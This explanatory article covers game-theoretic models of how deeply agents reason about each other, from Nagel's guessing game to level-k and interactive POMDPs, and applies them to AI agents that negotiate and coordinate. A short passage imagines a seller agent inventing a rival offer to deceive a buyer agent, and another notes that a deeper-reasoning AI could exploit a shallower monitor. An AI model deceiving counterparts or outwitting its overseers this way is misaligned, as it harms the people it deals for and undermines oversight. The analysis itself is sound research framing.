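# How deeply AI agents model each other, and what follows for exploitation, coordination and deception

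## Reasoning about what others will do, and the question for AI

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others choose. Firms setting prices face such decisions, as do drivers approaching a narrow bridge. To choose well, each has to predict someone who may also be predicting them. Ann's choice depends on what she expects Bob to do, and Bob's depends on what he expects Ann to do, so Ann has to consider what Bob expects of her. Reasoning depth is the number of these nested steps behind a choice. Textbook analysis often assumes the chain of steps never ends. People cannot reason through endless steps, and it is an open question how many steps AI systems take.

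### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each for every combination of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) starts with about the smallest interesting case. Ann chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right, and neither sees the other's choice. Both receive 1 if the outcome is up and left, or down and right, and 0 otherwise.

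A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. If Ann is sure that Bob will go left, her best response is up. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Ann and Bob's game has two equilibria in which both choose a definite action (up and left, or down and right) and a third in which each tosses a coin to choose.

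Some games have only randomized equilibria. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who can predict the opponent's choice wins, so in equilibrium both players choose at random, showing heads half the time.

### The guessing game

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) used a simple game to reveal players' steps of reasoning. Everyone in a group simultaneously picks a number from 0 to 100. The player closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two thirds and known to everyone in advance, wins a fixed prize. Players who tie share the prize, and the rest get nothing.

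Economists also call this the beauty contest, after a 1936 passage by John Maynard Keynes. He compared professional investors to readers of a newspaper that prints photographs of faces and rewards those who pick the most popular ones. A reader who wants the prize ignores her own taste and guesses the average opinion, or what readers on average expect the average opinion to be. Nagel points out that Keynes's contest corresponds to a fraction of one, so an observer cannot tell the steps of reasoning apart, because the best reply to an average of 50 is still 50 after any number of steps. With a fraction of two thirds, each further step gives a different number.

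| Step | Number chosen | What the player assumes about the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Nothing. The player picks at random, which gives 50 on average, or picks 50 because it stands out |
| 1 | 33.3 | They do not reason about anyone, and average 50 |
| 2 | 22.2 | They all expect an average of 50, and so choose 33.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | They all expect an average of 33.3, and so choose 22.2 |
| 4 | 9.9 | They all expect an average of 22.2, and so choose 14.8 |
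| n | 50 × (2/3)ⁿ | They all stop at step n − 1 |

The tenth step gives about 0.9, and later steps get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. (The arithmetic ignores a player's own effect on the average. In a group of sixteen whose other members average 50, the number that hits the target exactly is about 32.6 rather than 33.3.) At every step in the right-hand column, the player believes that everybody else stops exactly one step earlier, which is an odd assumption. Formal models of limited depth either keep it or soften it.

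Starting from 50 is also an assumption, but there is a second way to reach 0 that doesn't need it. One action weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the others do, and sometimes does better. It strictly dominates the other if it always does better. In the guessing game the average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and 66.7 weakly dominates every number above it. The dominance is only weak because if all the others choose 100, 80 wins the prize just as 66.7 would.

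A rational player, meaning one who chooses a best response to her own beliefs, loses nothing by ruling out every number above 66.7. If she also believes that the others are rational, she expects them to do the same, so the target cannot exceed 44.4 and she can rule out everything above that. If she believes that they also believe each other to be rational, the ceiling drops to 29.6. One more layer of belief lowers it to 19.8, and further layers keep lowering it until only 0 is left.

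The two chains are easy to confuse because both multiply by two thirds at each step. The chain from 50 predicts a particular number but relies on a guess about people who do not reason at all, while the chain from 100 gives only a ceiling but requires no such guess. A player who chooses 22.2 has taken two steps on the first chain. On the second, her number is not eliminated until the fourth round.

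Zero for everyone is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, and Nagel's proof is short. Suppose there were another, and take the highest number that anyone in it chooses with positive probability. Two thirds of the average must lie below that number, so the player who chooses it would have a better chance with something smaller. That contradicts the assumption that she was already playing a best response. (If the rules allow only whole numbers, everybody choosing 1 is an equilibrium as well.)

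Zero is the best choice for a player who expects the others to choose 0 too. But if the others average 30, the target is close to 20, and a player who has followed the argument to 0 will probably lose.

### What could justify the equilibrium prediction

Common knowledge is the usual way to guarantee that expectation. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement to a full room comes close to creating common knowledge. Identical private letters to each person in the room do not, because no reader can be sure what the others have read. If the players' rationality is common knowledge, they never have to stop crossing out guesses in the guessing game. This is why game theory is familiar as a theory of people who reason about each other without limit.

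This picture is partly wrong, because unlimited mutual reasoning in general guarantees something weaker than equilibrium. Game theorists have proved that if players are rational, and have common belief in each other's rationality, they will choose actions that survive the repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. No action is strictly dominated in Ann and Bob's game, so the theorem rules nothing out. Ann may go up because she expects Bob to go left, while Bob goes right because he expects Ann to go down. Both are rational, and each can believe the other is rational to any depth, yet both get 0.

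Even in the guessing game, the argument is delicate because the dominance is only weak. To reject 80, a player must allow a small chance that the others will choose almost any number. In the next round of reasoning, she must treat choices above 66.7 as impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this tension as a standing puzzle about weak dominance.

Equilibrium can also arise without players knowing what the others know. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) starts with the nearly trivial observation that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium by definition. In one of its examples, two players, Rowena and Colin, are in equilibrium and each is certain of the other's action, yet Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin is irrational.

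The main theorems in "Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" concern players who are unsure of each other's actions and assign probabilities to them. With two players, these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's probabilities. Only with three or more players must the probabilities be common knowledge, and any disagreement between the players must then come from differences in their information.

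Equilibrium therefore depends on correct beliefs about what others will do. Endless reasoning is one conceivable source of those beliefs, and experience is another. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of the field, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) hold that players with enough practice in similar games tend strongly to end up in equilibrium. These players don't need to think about anyone's reasoning, only to notice that the current game resembles earlier ones. But *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* proves that in some games no learning process can always lead to a Nash equilibrium, or even near one.

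Convention can also give people correct beliefs about what others will do. Two drivers who meet on a country road both keep to the side their country uses, and neither has to work out what the other is thinking. In Ann and Bob's game, history and shared culture can supply the correct beliefs that pure reasoning does not.

When a situation is new to the players and no convention applies, Crawford and colleagues argue that players can reach equilibrium only by reasoning, and that in many games the reasoning required is too complicated to be a believable description of how people think. Drivers sometimes need a reminder to take even the first step, which is to consider what another driver can see, and the researchers mention truck signs that read "If you can't see my mirrors, I can't see you".

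### The question for AI agents

AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, now meet each other in situations of this kind. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a one-week market for staff at its San Francisco office. Agents running on its Claude models wrote the advertisements and haggled, with $100 to spend for each person. They closed 186 deals for real goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. In the sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices.

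MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes an international competition in which the entrants' agents bargain with one another. Outside competitions, agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Developers also have several agents work as a team on one job.

It is unclear which justification for equilibrium fits these encounters. Two agents haggling over a snowboard may never have dealt with each other before, though their training will have included a great deal of human bargaining. They may or may not share conventions picked up from human writing. Reasoning alone could justify equilibrium if a capable enough machine reasons about its counterparts without limit, regardless of what people do. Some arguments about AI safety assume that AI systems reason this way. The question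 here is whether to make that assumption or to assume some finite depth of reasoning. The answer matters for exploitation, deception and coordination.

Exploitation means profiting from an opponent's predictable reasoning. Suppose a buyer's agent assumes every asking price honestly reflects what the seller needs, and always offers 10 percent less. A seller's agent that foresees this can ask 120 instead of 100 and receive 108 instead of 90. A buyer's agent that thought one step further would expect the inflated price and offer less.

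The setting is realistic enough for economists to model. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) describes a seller's agent that estimates what a particular customer would pay and a customer's agent that may work under a spending cap or a minimum gain. Xie's agents differ in information rather than depth of reasoning, but the stakes are similar. In a field experiment by Dubé and Misra that Xie cites, prices tailored to each customer raised expected profit by 19 percent over the best uniform price and cut customers' total gain from trade by 23 percent, even though most customers paid less.

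The seller's agent can also deceive, by writing that another customer has just offered 115 when no such customer exists. A buyer's agent that believes the message raises its bid, while one that considers what a seller without a second customer would write realizes that the message would be the same, and ignores it. The same difference in depth of reasoning could arise between an AI system and the person or program that monitors it, where more would be at stake than the price of a snowboard.

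Coordination is different because the agents want the same thing. Suppose two agents on a shared job lose their connection, and each must leave its results in one of two folders where the other will look. This is Ann and Bob's game again. Further steps of reasoning do not obviously help. An agent should use the first folder if the other agent expects it to, and the other will expect that if it thinks the same is expected of it, but the same argument supports the second folder.

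### Unable to go further, or unwilling

An agent may be able to reason further than its choice shows. Suppose that two players of the guessing game both write down 22.2. One chose it expecting the others to say 33.3, and could not have reasoned any further. The other can prove that 0 is the only equilibrium, but also expects the others to say 33.3. An agent's capacity is the greatest reasoning depth it can carry out correctly, and its chosen depth is the depth its action shows. The second player's chosen depth is 2, though her capacity is far higher, and she has played well if she judged the others correctly.

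In Nagel's steps, a higher step means both that a player behaves more strategically and that they believe the other players are more strategic too. A single answer cannot separate the two, but changing the opponents might. If the experimenter announces that the rest of the group are game theorists, a player who had stopped early because they expected less of the others will probably go lower, while a player who had reached the limit of their own reasoning cannot. A low answer can also make an agent's reasoning look deeper than it is. An agent that answers 0 may have reasoned its way there or may remember the puzzle from a textbook, which is a real concern with systems trained on much of what people have written.

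For AI, this distinction determines how reassuring shallow play should be. An agent that takes two steps of reasoning because it can't manage more will take no more than two against any opponent, until somebody builds a better agent. But if it stops at two because it expects its counterparts to take one, a single line in its instructions about who they are could be enough to change its behaviour.

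## How models of limited reasoning depth work

A player who stops reasoning after a few steps still needs some belief about the other players at that point. Models of limited depth differ mainly in what they assume about that belief. Economists developed the best-known models for games that people play once. AI researchers have a more elaborate one for agents that meet repeatedly and learn about each other.

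### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

The level-k model turns Nagel's steps into a general rule. A level-0 player does not reason about anyone and follows some simple habit, such as picking at random. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best response to level 1, and so on. If a(k) is the action of a level-k player and BR means "best response to", then

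a(k) = BR(a(k − 1)).

The starting point a(0) is the level-0 anchor. In the two-thirds guessing game, an anchor of 50 gives the familiar 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8.

The formula keeps the odd assumption that everyone else stops reasoning exactly one step before the player does. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) relaxed this assumption in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. Their players know that others differ in depth and correctly judge the relative proportions of the lower levels, but overlook anyone at their own level or above. The economists defend this by citing evidence that people overrate their own relative skill.

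Suppose a fraction f(h) of the population is at level h. A level-k player then believes that the fraction at level h is

g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for every h below k, and 0 for the rest.

Camerer and colleagues take f to be the Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ) τʰ / h!, whose single parameter tau (τ) is the average level. The ratio of level-k players to level-(k − 1) players is then τ/k, which falls as k rises. They suggest a tau of about 1.5.

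With that value, level 0 makes up 22.3 percent of the population and level 1 makes up 33.5 percent. A level-2 player in the guessing game believes that all other players are level 0 or level 1, so she scales these shares up to 40 and 60 percent. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player believes the shares are 27.6 percent for level 0, 41.4 percent for level 1 and 31.0 percent for level 2. She expects an average of 35.9 and guesses 23.9.

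| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Guess under level-k | Average expected under cognitive hierarchy | Guess under cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 50 | none | 50 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 22.2 | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 14.8 | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 9.9 | 34.3 | 22.8 |
| 10 | almost none | 0.9 | 33.5 | 22.3 |

Level-k guesses approach 0 as the level rises because each player assumes everyone else is exactly one level below. In the cognitive hierarchy, higher-level players still account for the level-0 and level-1 players, who keep the expected average high, and each new level adds a smaller group than the last. The guesses settle at about 22.3, which is two thirds of 33.5, the actual average across this population. A very deep player therefore gets the right answer in the cognitive hierarchy, while a level-10 player in the level-k model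 guesses 0.9 and loses against the same population. Camerer and colleagues point out that this also gives players a reason to stop, since beyond some level more thinking no longer changes the choice.

A level-2 player guesses 22 under the level-k model, as does a level-10 player under the cognitive hierarchy model, so researchers can't infer a player's depth of reasoning from a guess without first choosing a model.

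When tau is very large, almost everyone below level k is at level k − 1, so the cognitive hierarchy model behaves like the level-k model.

### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

So far every player above level 0 has picked an exact best response. Quantal response relaxes this, making better actions more likely without making them certain. If u(a) is the payoff a player expects from action a, she chooses it with probability

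P(a) = exp(λ u(a)) / Σ exp(λ u(b)),

where the sum runs over all her actions b. The precision λ measures how sensitive she is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 she picks at random, and as λ grows she approaches a best response. Take two actions worth 10 and 8. With λ = 0.5 she picks the better one 73 percent of the time, and with λ = 2 she picks it 98 percent of the time. If the second action were worth 9.9, even λ = 2 would give only 55 percent, since a mistake would cost her very little.

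Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) note in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* that multiplying every payoff by a constant changes the prediction, so a precision fitted to payoffs in dollars is wrong for the same payoffs in cents.

Noise and shallow reasoning are different departures from textbook rationality. Players in a quantal response equilibrium make errors but hold correct beliefs about how often others err, whereas players in the cognitive hierarchy respond without error to wrong beliefs. The two models are still mathematically close. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, derives the cognitive hierarchy as a special case of a model in which noisy players underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. A modeller can also combine the two by replacing best response with quantal response at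 every level. A combination of this sort predicted best when Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five kinds of model on ten sets of experimental data.

### Depth that goes round in a circle

In the guessing game, each level-k step brings the player closer to the Nash equilibrium. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game in which level-k reasoning does not converge to equilibrium, no matter how many steps the player takes.

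Two players each ask for a whole number of units from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other receives an extra 20 units. The natural starting point is 20, the largest amount on offer. The best response to 20 is 19, which yields 39, and the best response to 19 is 18, which yields 38. This continues down to 11, the best response to 12. Nobody can undercut a request for 11, so the best response to it is 20, the largest guaranteed amount.

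A level-9 player therefore asks for 11, a level-10 player for 20 and a level-11 player for 19. A level-12 player asks for the same amount as a level-2 player. The requests repeat every ten levels and never settle, because the game has no equilibrium in which both players ask for a fixed amount.

The game has an equilibrium in which both players randomize, asking for 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 with probabilities of 25, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. Each of these requests earns 20 on average, the amount a player can guarantee by asking for 20 without reasoning about the other player.

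The cognitive hierarchy model avoids the cycle. With tau at 1.5 and level-0 players asking for 20, players at levels 2 to 4 ask for 18, and those at higher levels ask for 17. Asking for less does not pay, because so few of the other players ask for 17.

Camerer and colleagues describe another game like Arad and Rubinstein's, in which firms decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 if there isn't, while a firm that stays out earns 0.5. Suppose there is room for 30 percent of a large number of firms. Level-0 firms toss a coin. Level-1 firms expect half to enter, so they stay out. In the level-k model, level-2 firms expect nobody to enter, so they all enter, which keeps level-3 firms out, and the levels alternate forever. In the cognitive hierarchy with tau at 1.5, level-2 firms enter and every higher level stays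 out. Total entry comes to about 36 percent, not far from the equilibrium figure of 30 percent, although no firm has reasoned its way to an equilibrium.

Depth also matters more in some games than in others. In *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games*, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno (2018) compared the stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other, with the snowdrift game, where each does best by doing the opposite. In the stag hunt, all levels above 0 make the same choice, whatever proportions of lower-level players they assume. In the snowdrift game, the choice can change from one level to the next, and from level 2 upwards it depends on those assumed proportions.

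### Agents that track each other's beliefs

These are one-shot games, but agents that interact for longer can observe what happens and revise their beliefs. The standard AI model of a single agent in a world it cannot fully see is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, updates them after every observation, and chooses actions based on their expected long-run reward. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend this to an interactive POMDP, in which the agent is also uncertain about other agents. They first published the framework in 2005.

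In the example, one door hides a prize worth 10 and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and lets the agent hear a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85 percent of the time. An agent looking one turn ahead should open the opposite door rather than listen only if it is more than 90 percent sure where the tiger is. One growl is not enough, but two from the same side make it 97 percent sure.

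Now a second agent stands in front of the same doors, and the tiger moves at random whenever either agent opens one. Growls heard before the move no longer help locate the tiger, so the first agent needs to know whether the second has opened a door. It may hear a creak, though creaks can be misleading too. It can also consider what the second agent has probably heard and whether that was enough for the second agent to open a door.

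To do this, the first agent stores a probability for every combination of a state of the world and a model of the other agent. Some of these models are crude, such as "it picks every action equally often". Others contain the second agent's abilities, its rewards and its current beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first. After each turn, the agent goes through its stored combinations:

1. It works out what the other agent would have done if this model of it were right.
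2. It works out where both agents' actions would have left the world.
3. It works out what the other agent could have observed, and updates the beliefs inside the model to match.
4. It multiplies the old probability by the chance of all these events and of its own latest observation, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The third step is an update of the same kind, one level down, so the procedure needs a floor. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build theirs from the bottom. A depth-0 agent has beliefs about the tiger only and treats the other agent as noise. A depth-1 agent has beliefs about the tiger and about depth-0 models of the other agent, a depth-2 agent also considers depth-1 models, and so on. (Their count runs one behind the level-k count. A depth-0 agent already chooses its best action against random noise, as a level-1 player does, so depth k here corresponds roughly to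 level k + 1.)

An agent of depth k has detailed models only of depth k − 1 or less, so it has no accurate model of an opponent at depth k or above. Updating on evidence shifts probability among the agent's existing models but cannot add a new one. Against a deeper opponent, the agent therefore ends up believing whichever shallow model best fits the evidence, and a deceiver can exploit this. The agent may still predict the opponent's next action correctly, since agents of different depths often choose the same action.

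An agent also cannot include opponents of equal depth among those it models, because a complete model of an equal would contain that equal's model of the agent, which would contain the agent's model of the equal, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this obstacle to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, both of which involve self-reference. An agent can avoid the regress by solving directly for an equilibrium, but then it has to assume that the others will play their equilibrium strategies.

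Even when the depth is finite, each extra level multiplies the computation required. If an agent considers M models at every level, reaching depth k means solving on the order of Mᵏ single-agent problems, so ten models and a depth of 3 mean about a thousand. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) calls this the "curse of nested reasoning". It aggravates two other problems, the enormous number of possible beliefs and the exponential growth in possible plans as the agent looks further ahead. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduce the first problem by keeping only a random sample of beliefs at each level, but this doesn't reduce the number of plans.

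Any machine that models other agents recursively has to stop at some depth, and faster hardware adds relatively few levels, so the limit does not come from human psychology.

### What level 0 does

Every level above 0 responds to level 0, either directly or through the levels in between, so a model that is wrong about level 0 is also wrong about the levels above it. Camerer and colleagues assume that level-0 players choose uniformly at random, and they call this a "placeholder assumption".

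In the two-thirds game, a guess of 28 is level 1 if the player's anchor is 42, level 2 if it is 63 and level 3 if it is 94.5. A researcher who can choose the anchor after seeing the guess can therefore assign the player almost any depth. Arad and Rubinstein mention a case where something like this may have happened. A level-k model of a hide-and-seek game fitted the data best with many players at levels 3 and 4. But when Penczynski analysed the arguments players gave in the same game, the arguments had no common starting point, and only a few players had gone more than two steps from where they began.

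The 11–20 game largely avoids this problem. Asking for 19 is the best response both to a player who asks for 20 and to one who picks at random. Level-k also assumes, implausibly, that players are certain what others will do, but this game doesn't require that certainty. Asking for 18 is best for anyone who thinks that more than 52.5 percent of the others will ask for 19. Few other games depend so little on these assumptions.

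One response is to estimate level-0 behaviour from data instead of assuming it. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, pooled 13,863 choices from 142 two-player games. They tested simple rules that a person might follow without predicting what others will do, and the best combination used four of them. In that combination, a level-0 player leans towards actions with the highest possible payoff, actions with the best worst case, actions that could lead to the most equal outcome, and actions that would give the highest payoff if both players did the same thing. The rule favouring equal outcomes had by far the largest weight.

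Wright and Leyton-Brown judged each version by how well it predicted games they had held back. The new anchor improved the predictions of level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and the cognitive hierarchy with quantal response, although they had selected the rules using only the last of these. This is good evidence that the rules capture something real, but it does not fully justify the anchor, because the rules use only payoffs. They also describe an experiment by Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden with three games in which every option was strategically equivalent to every other, so any anchor based on payoffs had to be the same in all three. The results ruled out a single anchor combined with a single distribution of levels, so either the labels on the options matter or people change their depth from game to game.

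Changing the anchor also changed the estimated depth of reasoning, even though the players' choices were the same. When level-0 players were assumed to choose at random, the median estimate was that 32 percent of people were at level 0. The median rose to 37 percent with the four rules and to 58 percent with a richer version of them.

### Whether the levels do any work

If improving the account of level 0 keeps moving players out of the higher levels and into level 0, a good enough account might explain everyone's behavior without the higher levels.

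An earlier system called GameNet, which used a neural network to learn level-0 behaviour from data, seemed to show that the higher levels were unnecessary, because it predicted people best without them. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2026) explains this result. It proves that GameNet's supposedly level-0 network was flexible enough to predict an opponent's action and respond to it, so strategic reasoning could have moved into level 0.

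Their replacement, which cannot do this, relies on a definition from *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018), also by Wright and Leyton-Brown. The new network first compresses the two players' payoffs in each outcome into a single number. It can still favour outcomes that are fair or good for both players. But without separate payoffs for each player, it cannot predict the opponent's choice from the opponent's payoffs and then pick the best reply using its own.

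The restricted network predicted as well as GameNet when it had higher levels on top, but without them it did significantly worse than even the crude model with random level-0 players. So the levels explain something, though less than the early models suggested. d'Eon and colleagues' versions put more than 70 percent of the weight on level 0, and a version that stopped at level 1 predicted about as well as one that went up to level 3.

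Clear-cut levels of reasoning are an idealisation, and they are hard to defend even in the 11–20 game, where they should work best. In *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018) fitted four models to the game and used them to predict play in five close variants. The models that predicted best assumed that players take each other's errors into account. The average level, tau, is not fixed either. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated it from ten data sets at between 0.51 and 0.59, about a third of the recommended 1.5.

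In some games, every level above 0 makes the same choice. In the two-player guessing game, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice against any opponent, and players at level 1 and above all pick it. An AI agent that answers 0 in this game has shown at most one step of reasoning.

Levels also don't distinguish a player's capacity from its chosen depth, since a player who cannot reason past level 2 and one who chooses to stop there both have k = 2.

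## How deeply people reason about each other, and why they stop

Economists have measured depth of reasoning since the early 1990s, mostly with students playing for small sums. In most of these experiments, the typical player acts as if she had taken one to three steps of reasoning. Researchers agree much less about why people stop there.

### How many steps people take

Nagel ran ten sessions of the guessing game, with 15 to 18 people in each. In four sessions the fraction was two thirds, and the first guesses averaged 36.7, with a median of 33. In three others it was one half, so each step of reasoning halves the number, and the average was 27 and the median 17. In the last three it was four thirds, so each step goes up from 50, and the median was 66, almost exactly one step above 50. Nobody chose 0 in the sessions with a half or two thirds, and only 6 percent chose anything below 10.

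In those seven sessions, almost half of the guesses were close to one or two steps from 50, and few fell between those two points. The gap suggests that people were reasoning in steps, since a vague feeling that low numbers are good would not leave a gap. Only 6 to 10 percent of players in each session went three or more steps. Going further than two steps would not have helped, because the best guess was about 25 when the target was two thirds of the average and 13.5 when it was half, both close to step 2.

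Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. Guesses fell quickly, and with a fraction of one half more than half of them were below 1 by the fourth round. This looks like deepening thought, but Nagel also measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50. Counted that way, step 2 remained the most common choice in every round. People learned where the group was and kept going about two steps beyond it. (With two thirds, the share at step 3 did rise from 12 percent in the second round to 25 percent in the fourth, so depth may have grown a little.)

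The guessing game encourages repeated calculation, so it might exaggerate how much people reason in steps. Stahl and Wilson (1995) gave 48 people twelve games set out as payoff tables, with no feedback between games. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) reports that many of these players could be assigned to a single type with a probability above 90 percent. Hardly anyone fitted a type that correctly anticipates how all other players behave, including those of the same type.

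Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) designed 16 two-person guessing games in which different depths of reasoning lead to very different guesses. Each player has her own multiplier and range of allowed guesses, and she earns more the closer her guess is to her multiplier times the other player's guess. For example, Ann could have a range of 100 to 500 and a multiplier of 0.7, and Bob a range of 300 to 900 and a multiplier of 1.3.

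- At level 1, Ann expects Bob to average 600, the middle of his range, and guesses 420.
- At level 2, she expects Bob to respond to 300, the middle of her own range, with 390. She guesses 273.
- At level 3, she expects Bob to respond to 420 with 546, and guesses 382.
- In equilibrium Bob guesses 300, the lowest number open to him, and Ann guesses 210.

A player who keeps choosing such particular numbers has probably reached them by reasoning. The experimenters also recorded which ranges and multipliers each player looked up. At level 1, Ann needs only Bob's range and her own multiplier. At level 2, she needs her own range and both multipliers, so her lookups are a second clue to her reasoning.

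Georganas and colleagues found that about 49 percent of the guesses exactly matched one of the four predictions. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, report that 49 percent of players were at level 1, 3 percent at level 3 and 16 percent at equilibrium. These players were a selected group, because anyone who failed a test on finding best responses was excluded.

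### The 11–20 game and the ring

Arad and Rubinstein gave their 11–20 game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column below shows the average amount each request would earn against the students' actual choices.

| Request | Steps from 20 | Equilibrium share | Observed share | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
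| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

In equilibrium, half of the players would ask for 15 or 16, but 7 percent did. Three quarters asked for 17, 18 or 19. When the students later explained their choices in writing, almost all of those who had asked for 18 or 19 described a chain of steps, as did 77 percent of those who had asked for 17. Only one student described a fourth step. Students who asked for less than 17 often said they had guessed, so the 13 percent in the bottom row are probably not deep reasoners. As in the guessing game, the most common choice was close to the most profitable one.

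These experiments all count steps from an assumed anchor. *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) avoided this by arranging players in a ring. In a four-player ring, each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. Player 4 has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. Everyone plays every position in two versions of the game, which differ only in player 4's payoffs and therefore in player 4's best action.

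A rational player 4 switches actions between the versions. Player 3's own payoffs have not changed, so she has a reason to switch only if she believes that player 4 is rational. Player 2 must also believe that player 3 believes this, and player 1 must reason one step further. The method still assumes that people who do not reason as far as player 4 will not react to a change in player 4's payoffs. This is a weaker assumption than specifying what a level-0 player does.

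Kneeland found that 93 percent of people were rational, 71 percent also believed that others were rational, 44 percent also believed that others believed this, and 22 percent went at least one step further. A level-k player passes the first k of these tests, so the figures are roughly the shares of people at or above levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. People reasoned more deeply here than in the guessing game, perhaps because the ring game shows each step of the reasoning separately.

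Average depth also varies with the people and the game. Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted their cognitive hierarchy model to many games and found a higher tau in more educated groups and in simpler games, though a single tau for all the games predicted almost as well. The 11–20 game gives a tau of 2.36, at least four times Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates from pooled data. Even so, choices that clearly reflect four or more steps are uncommon.

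### What happens when the opponents change

A player may stop at two steps because she expects others to stop at one. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) tested this by changing the opponents in the two-thirds game. Undergraduates played in groups of eight for a $10 prize. Some faced each other, some faced seven economics graduate students trained in such games, and others faced seven computers that picked numbers at random.

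| Opponents | Players | Average guess | Median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 33 |
| Graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 27 |
| Random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 33 |

Against graduate students, 10 percent of the undergraduates guessed below 1, which none did against each other.

Playing against the computers tests ability more cleanly. Everyone knew how the computers chose, and the best guess against them is 31.8, so even the deepest thinker should take exactly one step of reasoning. Only 49 percent guessed between 30 and 37, and Agranov and colleagues conclude that about half of their players could not take a single step. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), an experiment mainly about language model opponents, 59 of 72 people found the best response in a similar nine-player contest, so the share probably depends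 on the group and the instructions.

A further 54 students each made eight guesses on one sheet of paper, one for every mix of opponents from seven computers to seven graduate students. The average guess fell each time a graduate student replaced a computer, from 38.6 to 30.8. When Agranov and colleagues fitted the cognitive hierarchy to these guesses, tau rose from 0.81 to 1.62. The margins of error are wide, but the same people's estimated depth of reasoning doubled because their opponents changed.

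Most of the students behind this average fell into two very different groups. About 43 percent lowered their guesses steadily, from 34.3 against computers to 16.2 against graduate students. Another 44 percent raised and lowered their guesses without a pattern and averaged about 45 whoever they faced. Most of the rest wrote the same number every time. The first group's level of reasoning depended largely on what they believed about their opponents, but it is doubtful whether the second group can be said to have a level at all.

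Chess players practise thinking ahead about an opponent, yet Bühren and Frank found that they guessed much like everyone else in the two-thirds game, according to Agranov and colleagues. Beliefs might also explain this result, if chess players don't expect the people around them to reason deeply. Or perhaps skill at chess does not transfer to guessing games.

### What another step costs

Thinking takes effort, and a player may stop when the next step no longer seems worth it. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, build a model on this idea. Each further step has a cost, which reflects the player's skill at such problems, and a benefit, which depends on the payoffs. If c(k) is the cost of the k-th step and v(k) its benefit, she reasons up to the last step K before

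c(K + 1) > v(K + 1).

She may still act at a lower depth. If she expects her opponent to act at depth b, her chosen depth is, in simplified form, the smaller of K and b + 1.

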